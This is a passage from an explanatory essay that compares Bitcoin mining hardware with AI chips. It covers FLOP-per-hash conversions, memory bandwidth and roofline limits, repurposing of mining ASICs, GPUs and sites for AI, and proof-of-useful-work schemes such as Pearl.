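A mining ASIC can't do any of this imitation, because its adders are wired to one another in the order that SHA-256 prescribes.

### One hash, six values

We can also compare hashing and AI arithmetic without counting gates, by estimating how much AI arithmetic a different machine could have done with the electricity used for one hash.

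Bitmain's *S21 XP Product Manual* (2024) gives its mining machine 270 trillion hashes per second at 3,645 watts. Dividing the two gives the 13.5 joules per trillion hashes that the manual also lists, or 13.5 pJ per hash. For the H100, a GPU widely used for AI, NVIDIA's datasheet lists up to 700 watts and 1,979 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s. That speed applies only to matrices with zeros in a set pattern, which the chip can skip. For ordinary matrices it is half as high, about 989 trillion. The comparison is then:

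- 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s ÷ 700 W ≈ 1.41 × 10^12 FLOP per joule
- 1.41 × 10^12 × 13.5 × 10^−12 joules ≈ 19 FLOP per hash

This is a twelfth of the value from the gate count. A miner uses most of its electricity in hashing circuits, while a GPU also uses electricity to fetch instructions and move numbers to and from memory. The two chips also differ in their manufacturing and operating voltage.

The result slightly favours the GPU because Bitmain measures the whole machine's power at the wall socket, while the 700 watts cover only the GPU. If the rest of the server and its cooling add 300 watts per GPU, the result falls to 13 FLOP per hash. It also changes with numerical precision. At 64 bits, the H100's matrix circuits reach 67 trillion FLOP/s, which makes a hash equivalent to 1.3 FLOP. At 8 bits, a hash is equivalent to 38 FLOP.

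The value of a hash in FLOP also changes over time. Courtois and colleagues cite a mining machine announced for late 2013 that was to use 350 pJ per hash. By the same calculation, each of its hashes would equal 495 FLOP on an H100. Better mining chips have since cut the electricity used per hash by a factor of 26, and the FLOP value has fallen by the same factor, although the hash function is unchanged.

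The opportunity-cost conversion can also be calculated for a modern gaming card. In smashedsusan's *RTX 4090 Benchmark* (2023), the card computed about 21.8 billion single SHA-256 hashes per second with a password-recovery program. A mining hash takes two compressions instead of one, so the card could mine at roughly 10.9 billion hashes per second. It is rated at about 82.6 trillion 32-bit FLOP/s, so in the time one mining hash takes, it could do around 7,600 FLOP.

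The table puts the main results side by side.

| How to value a hash | FLOP per hash | What the number answers |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate each gate with floating-point numbers | 490,000 | What would a hash cost on a machine that could only do floating-point arithmetic? |
| Ask what a gaming card could do in the same time | 7,600 | What does the owner of an RTX 4090 give up by mining? |
| Count each word operation as one FLOP | 4,300 | How many steps does the algorithm have on paper? |
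| Compare gates | 230 | How large are the arithmetic circuits? |
| Compare electricity | 19 | How much 16-bit arithmetic could an H100 do with the energy? |
| Ask what the mining ASIC could do instead | 0 | How much AI work can existing miners take over? |

Apart from the zero, the largest value is about 26,000 times the smallest. All the calculations are correct. The value of 19 is useful for estimating what a power plant could supply if it stopped serving miners, and the zero is useful for judging whether the mining machines themselves could run a language model. The 4,300 is the hardest to use, although it sounds the most fundamental, because it assumes that XORing two words is worth as much as multiplying two floating-point numbers, which the gate counts contradict.

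### Counting information instead of operations

If operations are so hard to compare, a common unit might instead measure what goes into a computation and what comes out. Hawkins and Vuduc (2025), in *Back to Bits*, propose to do this with information theory, the mathematics that Claude Shannon developed in 1948 to measure communication. They treat a computation as a channel that turns an input X into an output Y, and measure its work by the mutual information between the two:

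I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the entropy of the output, −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), which measures in bits how uncertain the output is beforehand. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once the input is known. In an ordinary digital operation, the input completely determines the output, so H(Y | X) is zero and the mutual information equals the entropy of the output.

If two random bits are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, their XOR is too, so XOR scores one bit. Their AND is 1 only a quarter of the time, which makes it easier to guess, so AND scores 0.81 bits. A circuit that always outputs 0 scores zero bits.

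Hawkins and Vuduc rate hardware independently of the data it receives by taking the highest score that any distribution of inputs can produce. They call this score the compute-channel capacity, and multiplying it by the number of operations per second gives a speed in bits per second. The capacity can't exceed the number of input bits or the number of output bits. Comparing two numbers scores at most one bit, however long they are, because the answer is either yes or no.

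The measure would remove several complications. It treats floating-point and integer operations the same way, and operations on longer numbers generally score higher. Random errors lower the score, and entries known in advance to be zero add nothing. Moving data counts as a computation that leaves its input unchanged, so memory and arithmetic units could be measured on the same scale. The proposal also gives a theoretical reason for a US export-control rule that weights a chip's speed by the bit width of its inputs.

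When applied to mining, though, the measure depends on where the computation begins and ends. SHA-256 outputs 256 bits, so a hash could score up to 256. But a mining chip that has received its header varies only the 32-bit nonce, which limits the score to 32. If the output is just whether the digest meets the target, the result is so predictable that an average trial at the difficulty of late November 2026 yields about 10^−22 bits, and the whole Bitcoin network processes about 0.13 bits per second. A multiply-add with a 32-bit result scores at most 32 bits, so one hash counts as up to eight multiply-adds, one, or almost none, depending on the boundaries chosen.

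Agreeing on a boundary would fix that, but the measure still wouldn't show how useful a circuit is for a given task. Hawkins and Vuduc leave out what the bits mean, as Shannon did, because a general measure has to work for any task. A circuit that copies a 32-bit number therefore scores as high as the best possible multiply-add with a 32-bit result. A neural network has to both move data and add up products, and extra copying capacity can't make up for missing multipliers.

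## What does a neural network need besides arithmetic?

Extra multipliers can't make up for slow copying either. Simulations of physical systems often multiply a huge matrix, mostly zeros, by a list of numbers. *Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2008) gives figures for two computers that could do this work. One used Intel Xeon processors and had a peak speed of 75 billion FLOP/s, but its memory delivered only 5.9 billion bytes per second. The other used IBM Cell processors and had a peak speed of 29 billion FLOP/s, and its memory delivered 47 billion bytes per second.

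The task involves at most a quarter of a FLOP for each byte. At that ratio, the Xeon machine's memory could supply data for about 1.5 billion FLOP/s, and the Cell machine's for about 11.8 billion. The Xeon machine could therefore do this task at only about an eighth of the Cell machine's speed, even though it can do arithmetic two and a half times as fast.

A total in FLOP/s counts every operation that a machine's circuits could perform each second. A given task can use only the operations that the machine can supply with data in the order the task requires. So even if there were an agreed number of FLOP per hash, two machines with the same total could differ greatly in how well they train or run a neural network.

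### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

The number of operations a task performs for each byte it moves is called its arithmetic intensity. Williams and colleagues prefer "operational intensity", partly because the idea also works for operations that aren't arithmetic, such as those in a hash. Their roofline model sets an upper limit on speed:

achievable rate = the lesser of peak rate and memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity.

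On a graph of speed against intensity, the limit slopes upwards until it reaches the peak rate and then runs flat, like a roof. The corner is at an intensity equal to the peak rate divided by the bandwidth. In a task with a lower intensity, some of the arithmetic circuits are idle until data arrives.

NVIDIA lists a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100. Dividing the chip's 989 trillion FLOP/s by that gives about 295 FLOP per byte. A 16-bit number takes two bytes, so the chip has to do nearly 600 operations for every number it moves to run at full speed. Newer chips are similar. NVIDIA's specification for a site with 40,000 of its Rubin GPUs works out to about 200 FLOP per byte.

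Large matrix products easily exceed this threshold. Multiplying two square matrices with 8,192 rows takes 1.1 trillion FLOP. The chip has to transfer 403 million bytes to read both matrices and write the result, so the intensity is about 2,730 FLOP per byte. The arithmetic takes at least 1.11 milliseconds and the data transfer at least 0.12, and the chip can do both at once. In practice, it loads some data more than once because its fast on-chip memory is small, but it could transfer about nine times as much data before the transfer took longer than the arithmetic.

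When a language model generates text for one user, it produces one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip loads each two-byte parameter from memory, uses it for one multiplication and one addition, and doesn't need it again until the next token. That is 1 FLOP per byte, which limits an H100 to 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, or a third of one per cent of its rated speed.

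The usual remedy is to serve many users together, so that the chip loads a parameter once and applies it to all their tokens. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* shows that with 16-bit numbers, the intensity roughly equals the number of tokens the chip processes together, so a GPU needs about 300 of them. The table applies the full formula to a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs on an H100.

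| Tokens processed together | FLOP per byte | Upper limit (trillion FLOP/s) | Share of rated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.35 | 0.3% |
| 32 | 32 | 106 | 11% |
| 256 | 241 | 807 | 82% |
| 512 | 455 | 989 | 100% |
| 8,192 | 2,731 | 989 | 100% |

Training a model and reading a user's prompt are both in the lower rows, because the chip has all the text in advance and can process many tokens at once.

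### Room for the model and its users

Serving many users takes a lot of memory, because a language model stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens of each conversation to avoid computing them again. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) calculates the size of this store, called the key-value cache, for several models. LLaMA-3 70B needs 140 gigabytes for its 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each. Its cache takes 1.3 gigabytes for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens and 43 gigabytes for one of about 128,000.

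An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone fill most of the memory of two H100s. The caches for three hundred users with 4,000 tokens each would need almost 400 gigabytes more. The caches also reduce the benefit of serving users together, because the chip has to read each user's cache separately. In calculations for a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model, *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators* (2025) finds that the arithmetic intensity of text generation rises with the number of users but falls as their conversations get longer.

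Real chips can fall well short of even the memory limit. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) timed a model with about 7 billion parameters generating text for a single user. For each token, an H100 would need about 0.013 milliseconds to do the arithmetic at its rated speed and 3.93 milliseconds to read the necessary data at full bandwidth. The measured time was 14.83 milliseconds. Chen attributes the gap to the time the computer's main processor needs to start many small programs on the GPU. Recording the sequence of programs once and replaying it cut the time to 11.78 milliseconds. That is still three times the minimum set by memory bandwidth, so the time spent starting programs explains only part of the gap.

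The L4, a GPU with an eleventh of the H100's bandwidth, came much closer to its own limit, at 81 per cent, so Chen could use it to show how much the number of bytes affects speed. Storing the parameters in 4 bits instead of 16 leaves the number of multiplications unchanged, but it cut the time per token from 62 milliseconds to 17 with one software package, and only to 45 with another.

A chip that does arithmetic much more slowly can therefore be about as useful for generating text. NVIDIA's H20 has about a seventh of the H100's raw computing speed, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the H20 performs about as well on some tasks that involve running models, because its memory bandwidth is high.

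### Mining on a few dozen bytes

A mining chip needs almost no data. After the miner runs the first compression, the chip needs only the resulting 32-byte state and the 12 header bytes that precede the nonce. With those 44 bytes, it can try all 4.3 billion nonces, which it generates itself, and a successful trial produces a four-byte answer. At 4,336 word operations per hash, the chip performs about 390 billion operations for each byte in or out. An H100 needs to perform 295 floating-point operations for each byte it moves to or from memory to keep its arithmetic units busy.

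Bitmain's S21 XP, at 270 trillion hashes per second, gets through about 63,000 sets of nonces every second. Sending it 44 new bytes for each set would take 2.8 megabytes per second, less than a millionth of an H100's memory bandwidth. The answers take up even less. At the difficulty of late November 2026, one such machine would find a winning nonce about once in 73 years. (Mining pools also collect easier near-misses as evidence that their members are working, but those are tiny messages too.)

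Mining chips also save a great deal of energy by doing without memory. Patel and Singh give 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from a separate memory chip, compared with a few picojoules for a floating-point operation. The S21 XP miner uses 13.5 picojoules for an entire hash. At those values, a single fetch per hash would multiply the miner's electricity use by a hundred or more, though the memory figures are for an older manufacturing process and the memory packaged with current GPUs uses less. Part of a mining chip's efficiency comes from the task itself, so designers of AI chips can't copy it.

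### Independent trials and dependent steps

Each hash is independent of the others. Two miners on different continents, each with half the hash rate of a third miner, together have the same chance of finding a block as the third. They don't need to exchange results while they work. When someone finds a block, everyone else starts on a new header, but this happens only about every ten minutes.

Each training step runs a forward and a backward pass over a batch of text, then adjusts the parameters. The backward pass produces the gradient, a list of how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. The next step starts from the adjusted parameters, so it can't begin until they are ready. Training on 20 billion tokens in batches of 2 million takes 10,000 steps. More chips can shorten each step by dividing the batch among them, but the steps still have to run one after another.

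When chips split a training batch, each computes a gradient from its share of the text, and the chips have to combine these gradients before the step can end. For a model with 1 billion parameters, a gradient in 16-bit numbers is 2 gigabytes. If a model is too large for one chip, the chips also have to exchange partial results within its layers.

The roofline model covers these links too. *All About Rooflines* gives the example of two Google AI chips that share one matrix product. Each chip runs at 197 trillion FLOP/s and can send 45 billion bytes per second to the other. If the matrices have sizes B×D and D×F, and each chip takes half of D, then:

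- each chip does B × D × F operations, which takes B × D × F / (1.97 × 10^14) seconds
- it sends B × F partial sums of two bytes each, which takes 2 × B × F / (4.5 × 10^10) seconds

B and F cancel out, so the arithmetic takes longer than the transfer only if D is greater than about 8,755. With a smaller D, the chips spend part of their time waiting for each other, no matter how many inputs they process together.

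This is why AI companies work so hard on the connections between chips. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with other GPUs over NVIDIA's own links, and NVIDIA states a figure of 3.6 terabytes per second for the Rubin generation. Connections across a whole cluster are slower. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, by Araujo, Chow and colleagues, describes the networks that OpenAI and Microsoft use for their largest training clusters. The design gives each GPU 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second and can connect 131,072 GPUs with no more than three switches between any two. According to the hardware site ServeTheHome, NVIDIA presented a design at the 2026 Hot Chips conference that gives each Rubin GPU twice that speed. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026) report in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric* that the Virgo network links 134,000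 of Google's own chips and can carry up to 47 petabits per second between two halves of the system.

The slowest transfer determines when a step can finish, so high average speed isn't enough. A single step can involve many millions of transfers, according to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), and one late arrival can leave GPUs idle. Araujo and colleagues report that when an optical component failed briefly during a training run on 50,000 GPUs, it interrupted links to only three machines, but the speed of the whole job fell by about 25 per cent for a minute. A mining farm with the same fault would have lost at most the hashes of three machines.

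NVIDIA, which sells network equipment as well as GPUs, says that peak GPU performance alone no longer predicts how a large AI site will perform. Pilz and colleagues make a similar point about training, but add that an owner can fix a poor network fairly cheaply, typically for 10 to 20 per cent of the cost of the whole system.

### Tolerating errors

A single wrong bit ruins a hash, but a miner can tolerate a few ruined hashes because it discards nearly every digest anyway and can check an apparent winner again with exact hardware. Sergio Lerner pointed this out in *Faster SHA-256 ASICs using carry reduced adders* (2015), on the blog Bitslog, and suggested making the circuit smaller and faster by using adders that ignore long carries, which are rare. Lerner estimated a speedup of about 5 per cent.

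Vilim, Duwe and Kumar (2016), in *Approximate Bitcoin Mining*, tested the idea by simulating several circuits. An adder that handled carries across up to 16 positions made a mistake about once in 22,000 additions. One pass of SHA-256 in their design needs 192 such additions, so about 0.9 per cent of passes went wrong. Each mining hash takes two passes, so about 1.8 per cent of full hashes were wrong. With a limit of 8 positions, 2.3 per cent of additions were wrong, which spoiled nearly every hash, and the miner would have lost money on electricity.

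The best design raised estimated mining profit by 30 per cent. Half of the increase came from the faulty adder and half from running the chip so fast that some signals arrived too late. Vilim and colleagues made the estimate by applying the relative changes from their simulations to the published speed and power of a Bitmain chip, without building their own. That estimate may be too high, because their figures for the circuit's speed and area imply only about 8 per cent more correct hashes from the adder, and its power consumption also rose.

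Another reason neural networks tolerate errors is that a unit adds up thousands of products, so small rounding errors partly cancel out, and a slightly wrong sum usually leads to a similar output. Nearly every number in the calculation can be a little off. Patel and Singh report that some methods store parameters in three or four bits with very little loss of accuracy.

The size of an error matters in a neural network but not in a hash. In models with more than about 6.7 billion parameters, a few of the values passed between layers are often around a hundred times larger than the rest. An 8-bit format has only 256 levels, so if the scale has to cover the large values, a typical value is about one level from zero and loses most of its detail. Simple conversion to 8 bits therefore damages these models badly, and engineers have to treat the large values separately, for example by keeping them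 at higher precision.

Mistakes also last longer in training than in mining, because a badly wrong gradient changes the parameters from which every later step starts, while a faulty hash wastes only one trial. An adder that occasionally drops a large carry could be profitable in a mining chip and harmful in an AI chip, even though both tasks count as error-tolerant.

### Running more than one program

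Bitcoin miners can use a fixed circuit because the function they compute stays the same, but neural networks keep changing. Developers trained them mostly with 32-bit numbers until the 2010s, then moved to 16 bits, and Pilz and colleagues see a further shift to 8. Network designs change too. Early language models stored a separate set of keys and values for each part of the attention step. Many later models share them between parts to save memory, and the Chinese company DeepSeek compresses them further. Some start-ups are designing ASICs for the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, but even these chips have to load different parameters for different models.

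A GPU can run a new network design if someone writes good software for it. Pilz and colleagues cite an assessment that AMD's MI300X was less useful than the H100 for large-scale training, despite its higher theoretical speed, because of the software available for it. New software can't adapt a mining ASIC, because its wiring is fixed.

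## Which parts of the mining industry can be turned to AI?

Mining companies own chips, buildings and connections to the power grid, some of which are much more useful for AI than others. Bitcoin-mining ASICs are almost useless for AI, but some graphics cards made for mining can run small language models. The buildings and grid connections are in such demand that several companies have stopped mining to make room for AI.

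### Mining ASICs

A mining ASIC can't run a neural network, because it has no multipliers and nowhere to store the parameters. Its adders are wired for SHA-256 and can't take other numbers as input. Even if they could, the sums would be inaccessible, because the chip checks each digest internally and outputs only the nonces that succeed.

Two recent papers propose using the chip's physical behaviour instead. In reservoir computing, an input disturbs a physical system that responds in a complicated way, such as water in a bucket. Sensors record the response, and a computer learns a weighted sum that turns the readings into an answer. Only the weights need training. The system must respond differently to different inputs and keep a trace of recent ones.

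Angulo de Lafuente, Veselov and Goodman (2025), in *Toward Thermodynamic Reservoir Computing*, suggested that old Bitcoin chips might be usable for reservoir computing at unusually low voltage. The signal would be the timing of a chip's answers, because every working chip computes the same digests from the same input. They lowered the voltage in steps and timed the shares, which are the near-misses that a miner reports to its pool. The timing varied more at low voltage, but they had fewer than 1,000 shares for each setting and warned that the network connection or the miner's software could have caused the variation. They did not test the chips as reservoirs. Their projected 10,000-fold energy saving is theoretical, and the formula behind it actually gives a number with about 3,000 digits.

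*Speaking to Silicon* (2026), by the same authors, reports a test on NARMA-10, a standard task of predicting the next value of an artificial series that depends on the last ten values and inputs. They encoded the inputs in the data they sent to a miner and trained a weighted sum of the timings to make the predictions. The error was 0.866, on a scale where always guessing the same value scores 1.0. If they scaled the error in the usual way, by the standard deviation of the series, the predictions accounted for only a quarter of its variance (1 − 0.866² = 0.25).

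It is also doubtful that the signal came from the silicon. Shares arrive at random, like blocks, so the standard deviation of the gaps between them should be about equal to the average gap. At the setting recommended for reservoir computing, it was only 9 per cent of the average. Hashing wouldn't produce such regular gaps, but software that reports shares in batches could.

The throughput is tiny in any case. The recommended setting is for the Antminer S9, an old Bitmain machine, and lowers its clock speed so that it computes about 8.7 trillion hashes per second instead of 14 trillion. Each share takes 4,096 × 2^32 hashes on average, or 17.6 trillion, so the machine supplies about one timing every two seconds. An A100 running at its rated speed does more than 600 trillion FLOP in that time.

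*Speaking to Silicon* also claims that a miner could use timing to tell, after five of SHA-256's 64 rounds, that a hash will fail, and could then stop early and save 92 per cent of the energy. That figure is the share of rounds skipped, 1 − 5/64. The paper's computer-checked proof shows that stopping there can't save more than this, but it doesn't show that anyone can predict the failures. The evidence for prediction is a classifier that got 30 test cases right, only seven of them successes. Each timing covers trillions of hashes, so it can't show what happened in the first five rounds of any one hash.

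### Mining GPUs

Ethereum, another digital currency, relied on miners until September 2022, when it switched to a system in which people who lock up coins as a deposit add the blocks. Its miners mostly used graphics cards, because its hash depended on memory much more than on arithmetic.

Xing (2025) describes the steps in *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*. The miner's program scrambles the block header and a nonce into 128 bytes, which determine a position in a table of several gigabytes. The program reads 128 bytes from that position and mixes them in, and the result determines the next position. After 64 reads, it condenses the result into a digest and compares that with the target.

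Computing one Ethereum hash requires 64 reads of 128 bytes each, or 8,192 bytes in total, whereas a Bitcoin chip needs almost no data. The card that Xing tested, NVIDIA's CMP 170HX, has a memory bandwidth of 1,493 billion bytes per second, which limits it to about 182 million Ethereum hashes per second. Its rated speed is 164 million, or 90 per cent of that limit.

NVIDIA launched the CMP 170HX in 2021 as a card for mining only. It has the same core design and top clock speed as the A100, but 70 active processors instead of 108 and 8 gigabytes of memory instead of 40 or 80. NVIDIA left the memory bandwidth almost intact but restricted the "fused multiply-add", an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step, which most neural-network programs rely on.

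With ordinary software, the card reached 0.39 trillion 32-bit FLOP/s, about a thirty-second of the 12.6 trillion its circuits should allow. Xing then applied a workaround from a blog and compiled the test programs to use separate multiplications and additions. This raised the rate almost sixteenfold, to about 6.2 trillion. That is about half the theoretical speed, as expected when multiplying and adding takes two instructions instead of one.

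The workaround made no difference to 16-bit arithmetic, which seems to be unrestricted on the card's ordinary circuits. Even so, the widely used AI software PyTorch reached only 6.3 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, an eighth of the theoretical rate. The table shows each of these speeds divided by the card's hash rate, as in the opportunity-cost conversion.

| Arithmetic on the CMP 170HX | Trillion FLOP/s | FLOP per Ethereum hash |
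|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary software | 0.39 | 2,400 |
| 32-bit, separate multiplications and additions | 6.2 | 38,000 |
| 32-bit, theoretical | 12.6 | 77,000 |
| 16-bit, PyTorch | 6.3 | 38,000 |
| 16-bit, theoretical | 50.5 | 308,000 |

Changing one compiler setting multiplies the 32-bit conversion factor by sixteen, although the card and its hash rate stay the same.

Xing also ran a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to fit in the card's memory, in six formats ranging from 32 bits per parameter down to about 2. For comparison, Xing scaled down the A100's measured speeds, using the number of processors to scale the speed of reading a prompt and memory bandwidth to scale the speed of generating text.

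Even with the workaround, the card read prompts at only 14 to 45 per cent of the expected speed, probably because the software couldn't use the card's matrix circuits. The workaround helped the compressed versions of the model most. The 2-bit version read prompts 2.3 times as fast as before (the paper's abstract says more than three times), while the 32-bit and 16-bit versions gained nothing. Text generation, which depends more on bandwidth, reached 39 to 78 per cent of the expected speed. In three of the six formats, the card's energy efficiency when generating text matched or exceeded what Xing expected from the A100's results.

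The A100 has only 4 per cent more bandwidth, so it should mine Ethereum about 4 per cent faster. Yet Xing's percentages imply that it processes prompts 3 to 11 times as fast. A hash rate can't show whether the card has working matrix circuits or a restricted instruction, even when the two chips share a design.

The CMP 170HX would also be a poor choice for training large models. It exchanges data with the rest of its computer at about 1 gigabyte per second, a hundredth of what OpenAI's and Microsoft's networks provide for each GPU. The card is also rare. Xing estimates, from NVIDIA's reported mining revenue of $550 million in its 2022 financial year, that the company sold roughly 460,000 to 640,000 mining cards, of which 12,000 to 37,000 were this model. Many Ethereum miners used ordinary gaming cards, which have no such restriction and can run any model that fits in their memory.

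### Sites and power

A mining site has a large grid connection, land, and buildings with some cooling. AI companies need all of these, and a new grid connection can take years. In *The 2026 Hashrate Contraction*, nicosmid (2026), who writes a newsletter on mining, lists several companies that have changed course:

- Hut 8 is turning its Beacon Point mining campus into an AI data centre under a 15-year lease reportedly worth $9.8 billion.
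- IREN is replacing ASICs with GPUs and recorded a loss of $140.4 million in value, largely on retired mining hardware.
- Digi Power X stopped mining at its site in Alabama to convert it into an AI data centre.
- Cipher stopped mining at its main site and now builds space for AI computing.

IREN's accounts show that the company kept the site but wrote off mining machines and had to buy GPUs. Machines that still earn money can go to another miner. When Cipher sold its share of a joint venture in Texas in February 2026, the buyer, Canaan, also acquired 6,840 mining machines and added them to its own fleet.

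The buildings also need work. Digi Power X is converting its site to Tier 3, a standard for data centres that can service their equipment without shutting down. A mining farm can do without this, since it loses only the hashes it would have computed during a power cut. It also needs little more than an ordinary internet connection, so converting it for training means building fast networks from scratch.

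These conversions coincided with a fall in Bitcoin's hash rate. According to nicosmid, the seven-day average fell 10 per cent, from 1,070 EH/s at the start of 2026 to 964 EH/s on 12 May. The decline probably began earlier, since Luxor's figure of 1,033 EH/s for 23 November 2026 and the 8 per cent annual fall that Glassnode reported imply a rate of about 1,120 EH/s in late November 2025.

The November figure is also 7 per cent above May's low, although the two trackers may calculate their averages differently. The recovery could have come from smaller operators buying used machines from companies that were leaving mining, but it could also have come from new machines or old ones that their owners switched back on. The public record doesn't show which machines computed the hashes.

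Nicosmid attributes the contraction mainly to AI. The hash rate fell by nearly 40 per cent within weeks of China's ban in 2021, whereas the decline in 2026 was slow and came without a wave of bankruptcies. Companies were deliberately moving money and power to a business that paid better.

But the price of bitcoin had also halved, from a peak of $126,000 in October 2025 to a low of $60,000 around February, according to Schwab Asset Management's *Bitcoin Mining Economics and the Pivot to AI*. The report puts the cost of producing one bitcoin at about $95,000 for inefficient miners.

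A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Take an older machine that uses 30 joules per trillion hashes, on a network running at 1,000 EH/s. If the whole network consisted of such machines, it would use 30 gigawatts, or 720,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day. Miners receive about 450 new bitcoins a day, so leaving out transaction fees:

- at $126,000, they earn $56.7 million a day, or $79 per MWh
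- at $60,000, they earn $27 million a day, or $37.50 per MWh

The second figure is below the wholesale electricity price of $40 per MWh that Schwab uses, so the owner would save money by switching the machine off even if no AI company wanted the site. Bitmain's S21 XP, which uses 13.5 joules, would still earn $83 per MWh.

Bitcoin's fall in price can't explain why companies signed long leases with AI firms instead of waiting for the price to recover. The hash rate was also still falling in May, when bitcoin was, by nicosmid's account, about $20,000 above its low. But even then, a bitcoin was worth less than inefficient miners paid to produce it.

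Nicosmid doesn't say how much hash rate each conversion took offline, so we can't tell how much of the decline the conversions caused. At 13.5 to 30 joules per trillion hashes, the lost 106 EH/s would have used between 1.4 and 3.2 gigawatts. To explain the whole decline, the conversions would need to have removed more than that, because other miners were still expanding. Bitdeer, for example, had reached about 70 EH/s by March, more than six times its level a year earlier. The safest reading is that both causes contributed and strengthened each other, since a low bitcoin price makes an AI lease more attractive.

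A mining site also needn't switch entirely to AI. Schwab compared the net revenue from each use of a megawatt-hour, assuming the most efficient chips. Running AI models for customers earned the most and mining came second, while training models lost money. But customers use AI models mainly during business hours, so Schwab expects some sites to keep mining when demand for AI is low, which would require both kinds of chip.

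### Mining by multiplying matrices

Mining and AI could share the same chips if miners multiplied matrices instead of computing SHA-256. Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein (2025), in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, designed such a scheme. The miner starts with two n×n matrices, A and B, which could come from a neural network that it is running anyway. Then:

1. The program derives two "noise" matrices, E and F, from A, B and an unpredictable number set by the network.
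2. It multiplies A + E by B + F in small square blocks with r rows each, adding up the block products as it goes.
3. It hashes each intermediate block. A small enough hash wins, as in Bitcoin.
4. It subtracts the contribution of the noise, which leaves the product of A and B.

Without the noise, a miner could choose matrices full of zeros and skip the multiplication. Completely random noise would prevent this, but removing it would take two more full multiplications. Each noise matrix is therefore the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one, so removing it takes much less arithmetic. For matrices with n = 40,000 rows and blocks with r = 128, adding and removing the noise takes about 2 per cent extra arithmetic (6r/n), not counting the hashing.

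If A and B are zero, noise of this kind lets the miner take a shortcut to the final result, because only E and F have to be multiplied and their structure is simple. The scheme therefore hashes the intermediate blocks. Each block on its own looks like the product of random matrices, and the designers conjecture that nobody can compute them all much faster than by doing the full multiplication. A 2026 conference version by Komargodski and Weinstein still relies on this conjecture.

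In such a network, converting attempts into arithmetic would make sense. The full product takes about 2n³ operations and yields (n/r)³ blocks, so each attempt requires

2n³ ÷ (n/r)³ = 2r³ operations.

With r = 128, that is about 4.2 million operations per attempt. The figure is the same for every chip because it counts operations performed in the attempt, not operations the chip could have done instead. Better mining software would raise the numbers of attempts and operations by the same proportion. If someone disproved the conjecture by finding a shortcut, both the conversion and the security would fail.

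Pearl, a digital currency with a network based on this scheme, launched on 27 April 2026, according to Philpot (2026). It uses whole numbers from −64 to 64, so its operations are 8-bit integer operations, not FLOP. By the end of May, the network's reported speed was 24 EH/s, which the fan site Lord of Pearls called 2.5 per cent of Bitcoin's hash rate.

That comparison only divides two numbers with the same unit name. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) estimates that Pearl's speed corresponds to about 320,000 RTX 3090 graphics cards. Even if each card could compute Bitcoin hashes as fast as the newer RTX 4090, at roughly 10.9 billion per second, together they would reach 0.0035 EH/s, the same as thirteen S21 XP machines.

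Pearl's "hash" isn't one attempt at a block either. Basu's figures work out to 75 trillion hashes per second for an RTX 3090, but the most common mining program tests only about 3.3 million blocks per second on that card. The published rate may count something closer to single multiply-adds, so anyone converting it would need the exact definition.

Even a sound conversion would show only how much matrix arithmetic the network performs, and that arithmetic doesn't have to be useful. The protocol checks that the miner multiplied the matrices correctly, but not where they came from. Basu wrote a mining program that multiplies random numbers, and a mining pool accepted all 44 of the shares it submitted. The most common program also seems to use random matrices. Basu found no software for running AI models in it, and it used less than 4 gigabytes of memory while mining.

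Basu concludes from this that the network does no useful AI work. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, which comes from one program and a pool with about a fifth of the network's hash rate. Basu also acknowledges that a search for text strings can miss hidden code. But miners have a clear motive to use random matrices. Basu estimates that running a real model while mining would cut their hash rate by 10 to 30 per cent.

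The cloud company Together AI discounts access to a language model by more than 25 per cent and expects the future value of Pearl's coins to make up the difference. Basu regards this as a subsidy, since the miners in the study don't run the model.

Pearl may have drawn GPUs away from AI. Basu reports that on the rental site vast.ai, the share of cheaper graphics cards in use rose from 57 to 94 per cent after miners adopted Pearl, and their rents rose by about 38 per cent. Rents for data-centre GPUs, which miners used less, rose by about 15 per cent over the same period. One miner moved five cards from an AI rental service to Pearl, believing the cards were still doing useful work for AI.

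The network could require miners to work on matrices from paying customers, but the miners would have to download them first. *SEDULity* (2025), a paper on a related scheme, points out that downloading the matrices may take longer than multiplying them. Two 16-bit matrices, each with 8,192 rows and columns, take up 268 megabytes in total. They would take about two seconds to download at 1 gigabit per second, and an H100 at its rated speed could multiply them in about a thousandth of a second.

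## Is a FLOP itself a consistent unit among AI chips?

Researchers who measure the AI industry add up the computing power of its chips in FLOP/s. This is safer than converting hashes to FLOP/s, because AI chips do perform the multiplications and additions that neural networks use. But one chip can have many FLOP/s ratings, and two chips with the same rating can differ greatly in how much useful work they do.

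### One chip, many ratings

NVIDIA's B300 brought in most of the company's AI revenue by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The table lists NVIDIA's main ratings, in trillions of operations per second, for the version in its GB300 servers.

| Bits per number | Ordinary matrices | Counting skipped zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.3 | none |
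| 16 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 8 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 15,000 | 20,000 |

Numbers with fewer bits are faster to process, but a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so software has to give each small group of numbers a shared scale to keep the results accurate enough.

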